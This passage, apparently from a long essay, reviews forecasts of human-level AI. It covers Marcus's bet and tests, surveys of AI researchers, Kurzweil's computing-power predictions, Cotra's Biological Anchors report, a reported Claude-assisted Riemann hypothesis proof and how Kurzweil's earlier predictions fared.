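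Gary Marcus doubts these dates mainly because he thinks that neural networks generalise poorly to cases unlike their training data, and that reliable intelligence also needs explicit symbols and rules. He has argued this since around 2000, before large language models existed. In 2022, after Elon Musk said he would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Other people added money, and the stake reached $500,000 according to Fortune (2022), but Musk did not respond. Goertzel disagreed with Marcus about the date but said that passing Marcus's tests would be real progress.

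Marcus proposed five tests and said that a machine would have to pass at least three:

- follow a film and explain what is happening;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters;
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

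AI looks close to passing the last test, if it has not already passed it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis originally took 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

That result weakens Marcus's argument about timing more than his argument about design. In 2025 he argued that models which write and run code had vindicated his call for hybrid systems, because the code supplies the symbols and rules. A language model working with a proof checker is a hybrid in the same sense. But if developers can build hybrids by connecting existing tools to a language model, the need for them is no longer much reason to expect a long delay.

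The cooking test remains much harder, for the reasons Brooks gives about touch and dexterity. But it is barely relevant to Kurzweil's forecast, because the standard he confirmed to Marcus in 2024 covers only cognitive tasks.

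## The middle view: surveys of AI researchers

Kurzweil and Goertzel expected human-level AI within a couple of decades, while Allen and Greaves doubted that a singularity would happen by the end of the century. Most AI researchers who answered surveys in the 2010s gave forecasts between these two positions. They thought human-level AI was more likely than not by some date between 2040 and the 2060s, and gave it a small but real chance before 2030.

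### Polls at conferences

Earlier polls had been more sceptical. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. Most thought it would take 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). In 2006, the organisers of AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference that included the field's surviving founders, asked participants for the earliest date when machines could "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", a higher standard than doing people's jobs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that of the 123 who voted, fifty said more than 50 years, fifty said never, and only nine chose a date within 25 years.

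Three years later, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers working directly on general intelligence. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives their median dates for a machine that passes the Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Some participants asked which version of the test was meant, and the organisers suggested one lasting an hour, because chatbots might trick a judge for five minutes.

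Assuming $100 billion of extra funding (misprinted as $1 billion on some forms) moved the participants' dates by only a few years. So even at a conference of AGI enthusiasts, most people did not share Ben Goertzel's view that the date depends mainly on money.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They avoided familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence", which might have put some people off. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist, assuming no major disruption to science.

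| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

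Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, complained in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, while 72 came from the AGI conferences and might be predisposed to early dates. This is a fair criticism of the overall median, but the most cited authors' median date was only ten years later for a 50% chance of human-level AI and two years later for a 10% chance.

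Müller and Bostrom's median year for a 90% chance of human-level AI leaves out the 28 people who answered "never" at that level. Counting those answers as later than any year would push the median well past 2075.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which kinds of research would contribute most, and respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Only 40% chose neural networks and 36% large datasets, although the language models of the 2020s depended on both.

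### Writing to every author

Later surveys invited everyone who had published at leading conferences, so their samples didn't depend on who attended. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences in 2016, and 352 replied. Their definition of high-level machine intelligence was more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". On average, respondents gave a 10% chance of this within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45.

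Katja Grace, who leads the project at AI Impacts, repeated the survey with nearly identical questions. In 2022 she and her colleagues received 738 replies from the roughly 4,271 authors they contacted (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In 2023 they invited authors from six publication venues instead of two and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results of both surveys.

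The last column below estimates what each survey implied for 2029, by drawing a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates.

| Survey | What would exist | 10% | 50% | 90% | Implied chance by 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 (2009) | A machine that passes the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 | 28% |
| Müller and Bostrom (2012–2013) | A machine that does most professions as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 26% |
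| Grace and colleagues (2016) | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2025 | 2061 | not given | 14% |
| Grace and colleagues (2022) | The same | 2029 | 2060 | not given | 10% |
| Grace and colleagues (2023) | The same | 2027 | 2047 | after 2110 | 14% |

Human-level AI in 2029 would therefore surprise the typical respondent, but it would not refute the surveys. The researchers disagreed with Kurzweil mainly about how confident anyone should be in that date.

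### Who attends and who replies

The most optimistic poll came from a 2018 conference in Prague, where 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within ten years, 28% thought it would take twenty, and 2% said it would never exist. According to the World Economic Forum, GoodAI and SingularityNET ran the poll. Both companies were trying to build general AI, and Goertzel headed SingularityNET. People who travel to a conference on human-level AI are more likely than most researchers to think it is coming soon. Opinions there still varied widely. Kenneth Stanley, then at Uber's AI laboratory, said it was "between 20 and 2,000 years" away.

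A survey of all published authors can still be biased if people with strong opinions are more likely to answer. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that her team tried to prevent this by paying respondents, sending reminders, and describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered the first questions in 2023 reached the end, so few left when they saw what the survey was about.

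People who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and they expected human-level AI sooner. In 2016, the average forecast was 30 years among respondents educated in Asia and 74 years among those educated in North America. A fully representative sample would therefore have given slightly earlier dates. The 2016 respondents also had fewer citations and less experience than those who didn't reply, but neither made a clear difference to their forecasts.

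### Every task or every occupation

The wording of the question affects the forecasts far more than who answers it. In each of the three surveys, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at every task and others when every occupation would be fully automatable.

| Survey year | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
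| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

These dates should be close together. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, so slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the gap.

Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. The order of the questions may be one reason. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about one especially difficult job may have led them to choose a later date. The question about tasks did not follow a similar exercise, and only that question told respondents to assume that science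 would continue without disruption.

The researchers' forecasts for their own profession show the same inconsistency. In 2016 the median forecast was that AI research would be automated in 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied. Yet they expected machines to be able to do every task, which would include the tasks involved in AI research, much sooner.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combines the two sets of answers from 2023 into one forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski found that people had reported the earlier date, for tasks, far more widely than the date for occupations. Combining the answers prevents anyone from choosing whichever date suits their case, but it doesn't show which answer a respondent would keep after noticing the contradiction.

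Wording also affected answers to the question about tasks. Half the respondents gave the year by which they expected a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34.

The method of averaging also affects the early dates. Suppose nine researchers give human-level AI a 1% chance within ten years and the tenth researcher gives it 90%. The mean is 9.9%, but the median is 1%. The 2023 answers were skewed in this way, though less severely. When people were asked how likely machines were to outperform humans at every task within ten years, the mean was 18% and the median 10%. When the question covered every occupation instead, the mean was 6% and the median zero. The "10% by 2027" in the published forecast is a mean, so it partly reflects a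 minority who thought early arrival quite likely.

### How the median moved

The forecast date for machines doing every task hardly changed for six years. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed machine-learning authors in 2019 and also got 2060, using a slightly easier definition in which machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance.

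Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date for human-level AI moved thirteen years closer. The date for automating every occupation moved 48 years closer but was still almost a century away. The earlier change from 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey to 2061 in the 2016 survey is weak evidence of growing pessimism, because the 2016 survey used a much stricter definition and most of the AGI enthusiasts were no longer among the respondents.

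AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace said its results were coming soon. The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a panel questioned between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record on forecasting questions of many kinds. The panel's definition of AGI has three main requirements:

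- The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It must be commercially available.
- Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

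People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition, which is that AGI arrives this century. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). This happens in the late 2050s, about midway between 2050 and 2065. The overall chance by 2039 is 20% (0.8 × 0.25).

These dates are no earlier than those of 2023, despite three more years of rapid progress and a definition that excludes physical work. However, the panel has different members, and the definition is demanding in other ways. A system that did most office jobs as well as an average employee would satisfy much of Müller and Bostrom's definition but fail this one. The panel did raise its expectations of AI's effects. When asked to rate AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, 53% of the experts thought it would most likely be a "technology of the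 century", like electricity, up from 38% nine months earlier.

### How the forecasts for single milestones turned out

The surveys also asked about narrower tasks, many of which AI has since learned to do. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts for 32 tasks with what AI had achieved by 2023. The table gives some of his results.

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | When AI did it |
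|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of StarCraft | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
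| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Routinely prove new theorems worthy of top journals, without help | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander at first found the 2016 group remarkably accurate and unbiased, because six tasks had arrived early and six were late. But this result depends on which version of the 2016 answers he used. In the medians that Grace and colleagues published, which combine both ways of asking, the history essay was forecast for 2026, not 2023. By those figures, at least eight tasks came early and four were late. The count was also unfinished. Nine tasks that AI had not yet mastered had a median of 2026 in Alexander's table, and any mastered before then would count as early.

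The 2022 forecasts were much worse. AI accomplished nine tasks earlier than the median forecast and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the range that respondents considered 90% likely. AI had already done some of them before the survey. Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, yet the median forecast for that task in 2022 was 2027. Such questions may have confused respondents, who could reasonably assume that nobody would ask about something already done. But that doesn't explain the errors on the five tasks that ChatGPT accomplished three months after the survey closed, which respondents had predicted would take four to ten years.

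Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, whatever the current date. If so, their predicted dates should have slipped by six years between 2016 and 2022. The median slip was three years, about halfway between that and no slip at all. The respondents were also poor at judging which tasks were easy. The order they predicted had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the order in which AI mastered the tasks.

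The largest revisions were in mathematics. Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast for when AI would routinely prove publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037. The median for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, moved from 2051 to 2027. In 2023, researchers still expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. Grace and colleagues note that nine months after that survey, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

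The experts on the 2026 panel may also have been too cautious. They predicted the longest software task that an AI system would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a skilled human would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR estimated 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

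Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well on the short-term questions for 2025, so a forecaster who does well on these questions is not necessarily right about human-level AI.

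## Does more computing power bring the missing software?

Kurzweil and his critics agreed that fast hardware was not enough. Kurzweil expected the software to follow roughly on schedule, while Allen and Greaves thought it depended on discoveries whose timing nobody could predict.

### Grind and insight

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) calls the first kind of progress "grind" and the second "insight". Grind comes from hard work and money, and people can predict it fairly well. For example, making a video game takes a lot of creative design, yet games are seldom absurdly late, though they often come out late. Moore's law is an extreme case, because the efforts of many engineers average out to steady exponential growth.

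An insight is an unexpected idea that opens up a field. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, to show how hard insights are to predict. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when somebody would prove it, and its age suggested that a proof was not close. AI looked even harder to predict, because the Riemann hypothesis was at least a precise statement that lacked only a proof, while nobody knew which insights AI lacked. The outlook would be better if any of several insights could lead to AI, but a forecaster would need good reason to assume this.

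Armstrong and Sotala describe many forecasts as "Moore's law hence AI", because the forecasts date AI to the year when computers match some property of the brain. Such a forecast holds only if the remaining work takes effort but no new insights, and its author has to show that. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often had not shown this. They thought whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer, was one of the few approaches for which somebody had made the case convincingly.

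Kurzweil expected brain research to supply the missing software. Engineers can plan for sharper scanners, but working out what the scans mean may take insights, and Allen and Greaves's complexity brake implies that such insights get harder to find.

### What $1,000 buys

According to a timeline in the German computer magazine Computerwoche, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second in 2020. In January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia launched the RTX 5080 graphics card at $999. It performs at most 5.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second on 32-bit numbers, the usual precision for graphics. On 4-bit numbers, which are precise enough to run many neural networks, Nvidia advertises 1.8 × 10<sup>15</sup>, assuming that the chip can skip half of the multiplications. Kurzweil used constant dollars, and $1,000 in 2005 had the buying power of about $1,600 in 2025,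 so his budget also covers the rest of the computer.

By the 32-bit count, the card fell short of his figure by a factor of

10<sup>16</sup> / (5.6 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 180,

which is 7.5 doublings. By the 4-bit count it fell short by a factor of 5.6, or 2.5 doublings. A curve that doubles every year and reaches 10<sup>16</sup> at the start of 2020 passes those two levels in mid-2012 and mid-2017. Kurzweil's curve was therefore about twelve years ahead of reality by the first count and seven by the second. The second seems closer to what he meant, since he was counting very simple operations in the connections between neurons.

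Speed per dollar was a little over 10<sup>9</sup> in 2005 and then doubled about every 15 months by the 32-bit count, or every 11 or 12 months by the 4-bit count. The 4-bit rate is close to the yearly doubling that Kurzweil started from, but he wrongly expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way's *Ray Kurzweil* (2004) quotes dates from the 2001 essay, in which the price of a brain's worth of computing falls from $1,000 in 2023 to one cent in 2037, which requires a doubling every ten months. Some of the past growth came from changes that can't be repeated indefinitely, such as moving from ordinary processors to graphics chips and from long numbers to short ones.

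In the *Computerwoche* timeline, $1,000 buys the computing power of a thousand brains in 2030, or 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second by his estimate. Even if speed is measured in 4-bit calculations, speed per dollar would have to double every five months from 2025 to reach that level.

Whether $1,000 already buys the computing power of a human brain depends on how much computing the brain does. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compared four ways of estimating this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The method that counts what neurons and their connections do gave 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Overall, he thought 10<sup>15</sup> was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and he put the chance that a machine would need more than 10<sup>21</sup> below 10%.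 He added that the right software might be very hard to create.

The table shows how many of the $999 cards would match each estimate, so the number of cards is also roughly the price in thousands of dollars.

| Operations per second the brain does | Whose estimate | Cards needed, 32-bit | Cards needed, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | Moravec | 2 | 1 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 18 | 1 |
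| 10<sup>16</sup> | Kurzweil | 180 | 6 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | Carlsmith, top of the range from counting the brain's parts | 1,800 | 56 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | Carlsmith, less than a 10% chance of needing more | 18 million | 560,000 |

If Carlsmith's middle estimate is right and low-precision arithmetic is enough, a $1,000 computer matched the brain's speed by 2025, five years after Kurzweil's date. Memory falls further short. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> connections, and storing one byte for each would fill the memory of more than 6,000 of these cards.

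Kurzweil was more accurate about large machines. He expected supercomputers to reach 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second in the early 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in November 2011. If speed had been the only obstacle, a well-funded laboratory could have built human-level AI around then.

### Programs that nobody designed

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The K computer could have done that many in

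10<sup>23</sup> / 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds,

or about four months. Real programs run well below a machine's top speed, so a year is more realistic. Even so, computers fast enough to train GPT-3 existed nine years before anyone trained it. What researchers lacked in 2011 was mainly knowledge. The transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses, dates from 2017, and few people in 2011 would have spent a supercomputer's time on so large a network without evidence that it would work.

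This is evidence against the view that trial and error with more computing power is enough to produce the software, but cheap computing also helped to produce the knowledge. As Legg had expected, researchers with fast graphics cards could try many designs and keep those that worked.

Training then turned computing power into software more directly. A language model starts with random weights. It is given a passage and predicts the next word, and a standard procedure then adjusts every weight slightly to improve that prediction. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can translate, summarise and write programs, although nobody wrote instructions for those tasks. Its developers understand the training procedure well but only partly understand the finished model.

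Developers have made the most progress with the third of Allen and Greaves's ways to get the software, building something from scratch. But Allen and Greaves had assumed that people would have to design it. Their complexity brake applies to human understanding, so it has less force against a method that needs so little of it. The other two ways have gone about as badly as the two had expected. According to the *Computerwoche* timeline, computers would simulate an entire human brain in 2025, but no group has come near that.

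Kurzweil was thus wrong about his main route to the software and right about his alternative, training large networks on books. Two of his errors were partly offset by other developments. The computing power that $1,000 buys fell short of his forecast, but AI companies spent far more than that. Brain research supplied few of the algorithms, but networks gained abilities through training instead.

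If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for the date and for trusting the growth of computing, but not for his account of where the software would come from. His later dates may still be unreliable, because errors that offset each other in one forecast may add up in the next.

Legg's reasoning was closer to correct, because he relied on machine learning instead of a full understanding of the cortex. But in 2009 he could not have inferred from hardware trends that a suitable learning method would be found within ten years.

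### Biological Anchors

The most careful forecast from computing power is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, usually called Biological Anchors. Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI, which is a better question than when a computer will match the brain's speed, because training is the step that produces the software. Her method has four steps:

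1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors, and weighted them by plausibility to get a probability distribution. The main ones start from the computing a human brain does and vary how far ahead the system must be able to plan, from seconds to years. The most extreme counts the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution.
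2. Forecast algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for the same result.
3. Forecast the price of computing and how much developers will spend, which together give the largest training run anyone can afford in each year.
4. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that developers could meet by then.

Her median was 2053, within a few years of the 50% dates in most surveys of the time. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post-mortem finds that most of the assumptions behind her forecast held up but that the date now looks about twenty years too late.

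The post-mortem relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's inputs, and those of Tom Davidson's later version, with data from Epoch AI. The important quantity is effective compute, which is the amount of computing in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. They were close on spending and chip prices. They made a small mistake by not accounting for longer training runs, and they badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which they put at 30% a year when it was 200%.

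A simplified version of the model shows how much each error mattered. The post-mortem puts the distance to be covered after 2020 at about twelve powers of ten. If effective compute grows by a factor g every year, covering it takes

12 / log<sub>10</sub>(g) years.

| Inputs | Growth per year | Years needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson forecast | 3.6 | 21.6 | 2042 |
| With the actual growth in computing only | 4.7 | 17.9 | 2038 |
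| With the actual algorithmic progress only | 8.3 | 13.1 | 2033 |
| With both | 10.7 | 11.7 | 2032 |

Cotra's own date is later than the one in the first row because she expected spending growth to slow eventually. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's full model, the result was 2030.

Cotra took her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly from one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 image-recognition network halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative system that nobody has built. Later research found that the rate differs about tenfold between tasks and is slow on easy ones, where the obvious improvements are used up. Image recognition was easy and frontier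 AI was hard, so she should have adjusted the figure upwards. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

Around the time of the report, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, distrusted its anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. As of 2026 no such shift has come. According to Astral Codex Ten, even the 2024 models that compute for longer before answering are too small a break to count. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come before 2050 either way, because if deep learning progressed slowly, people would look for another approach and find it. His argument resembles Armstrong and Sotala's case in which any one of several insights would be enough.

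The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two inputs that were little more than guesses. He was thinking mostly of Moore's law and mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing, but the estimate of algorithmic progress was the one that proved wrong. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that the result was too confident because Cotra had entered algorithmic efficiency and the halving time of computing prices as single values instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those its critics now favour.

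In Epoch's data, algorithmic progress adds up to a fairly steady threefold gain each year, even though it consists of ideas, which one might expect to be unpredictable. The gain may be steady because thousands of researchers contribute small ideas that average out, as chip engineers' improvements do. If the trend continues, forecasters can treat much of what looked like insight in 2012 as steady, incremental work. But they also need to know the rate, and although Cotra looked harder than most, her estimate of it was far off.

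The post-mortem's assessment of the model is also somewhat too favorable. It treats 2030 as roughly correct because many people now expect AI around then, but their expectations don't show that the forecast was right, and the median expert on the 2026 panel still said 2050. The data confirm only the growth of effective compute, and nobody has tested the twelve powers of ten. Even if training took a million times as much computation as Cotra estimated, growth by a factor of 10.7 a year would cover the difference in under six years. The forecast would be much further off if human-level AI needed something that current training methods can't produce at any scale, and the model can't be used to tell whether it does.

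### The Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala's example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had found. He released it as Lean code, without a conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked every step.

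Hardly anyone expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the expected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s in July and around 2035 a week before the announcement, but notes that many users there don't keep their forecasts up to date.

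People who had just watched an AI work on the Riemann hypothesis did no better. The hypothesis holds that all the points where a certain function equals zero, apart from a set that mathematicians already understand, lie on one line. In August 2026 an unreleased Claude model that Anthropic had asked to attempt a proof raised the share known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying it did not expect the model's techniques to lead to a proof. The mathematician James Maynard said in Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* that he saw "no pathway" from them to the hypothesis itself. Even a share of 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and some could lie off the line without lowering the percentage.

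Armstrong and Sotala were therefore right that nobody could date this insight. Whether computing power produced it is harder to say.

The August work looks a lot like laborious trial and error. Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself vet the approaches, while the staff did little more than encourage it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

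The proof took months of guided work. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. He says one of its suggestions, the length of a chain of constructions on which the argument depends, is the kind of thing that would astonish other mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it.

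In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) goes further and doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. He compares the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over Kasparov, which relied on brute force and did not generalise. The comparison is unfair because Claude is a general model that also writes prose and software, while Deep Blue could only play chess. Marcus is more persuasive about the conditions that made the proof possible. Lean can check with near certainty whether a proof is correct, and Claude could build on two million lines of formal mathematics that people had written over many years, whereas medicine and business have nothing similar.

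Computing power can therefore replace a good deal of insight where a machine can generate many attempts and check them easily. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the methods to work on anything that developers can definitely test, including AI research. Researchers can test a new training method, but each test may take weeks and a great deal of hardware, and a good benchmark score is much weaker evidence than a checked proof. No one outside Anthropic knows how much computing the Riemann proof took, and Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed the amount.

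It is also unclear how much insight the problem required. In March, Tao had said that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge thinks he and Claude found such ideas, but experts told Quanta Magazine that his outline made no sense to them, and written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Once mathematicians understand it, they may find a deep new idea or an enormous combination of known ones. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote it without AI and says it still has many problems. If he can fix them, there was another way to prove the result, and a person working alone was close to finding it.

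For forecasts of human-level AI, the proof's timing may matter more than its method. It came about 24 years earlier than Tao had guessed. An insight whose timing nobody can predict may come early as well as late, so Armstrong and Sotala's argument never supported sceptics' frequent inference that AI must be a long way off if it still needs insights.

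## How Kurzweil's earlier dated predictions turned out

*The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the 1999 book in which Kurzweil settled on 2029, also contains more than a hundred predictions for 2009 and about as many for 2019. Both years have passed, so people can check how well he predicts when technologies will arrive. Kurzweil has put his own success rate as high as 94%, while his harshest scorer puts it at 7%.

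### Kurzweil's own count

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book had made 108 predictions for that year. According to IEEE Spectrum, he judged 89 of them entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 102, or 94%. He called three partially correct and two about ten years off. He said the last was wrong but that he had meant it as a joke.

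That October, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed the same book's predictions for 2009 one by one in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, this time dividing them into 147. He rated 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He therefore rated 127, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct.

The "essentially correct" category affects how to read his forecast for 2029. In a film Kurzweil made, an AI named Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029, so he loses his bet with Mitch Kapor, but she passes in 2033. Kurzweil argues that his vision would still be essentially correct, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. That is a fair way to compare the two views, but if 2033 counts as a success, the forecast is really for the early 2030s. Kurzweil also says that most inventors fail because they get the timing wrong, so by his own account a few years can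 matter a lot.

### Rennie's objections

John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, reviewed Kurzweil's earlier predictions in IEEE Spectrum in 2010. He thought Kurzweil was very good on trends but left so many loopholes in most of his predictions that they were almost impossible to refute. In 2005, for example, Kurzweil told an audience that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and the surroundings. If he only meant that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, this was already true in 2005, because smartphones had been on sale for years.

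Rennie also objected that Kurzweil scored his own predictions too generously. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009. In January 2010 he defended this by saying that "many if not most" chips were already three-dimensional. Rennie cited a market survey's forecast that such chips would make up about a quarter of the memory market by 2015 and about 6% of the market for other chips. By October, Kurzweil had narrowed his claim to chips for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices, but he still considered the prediction correct.

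He graded his economic forecast in a similar way. He had predicted ten years of continuous expansion up to 2009 "despite occasional corrections", and he marked this as correct after the worst financial crisis in decades. By his own figures, US output fell by 2.4% in 2009, and output per person fell in both 2008 and 2009. Because the prediction allowed for "occasional corrections", it is hard to say how bad a recession would have had to be to make it wrong.

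Rennie noticed that Kurzweil accused critics of reading him too literally but relied on exact wording when it helped him. When he was challenged about displays built into eyeglasses, Kurzweil answered that he had never said they would be common.

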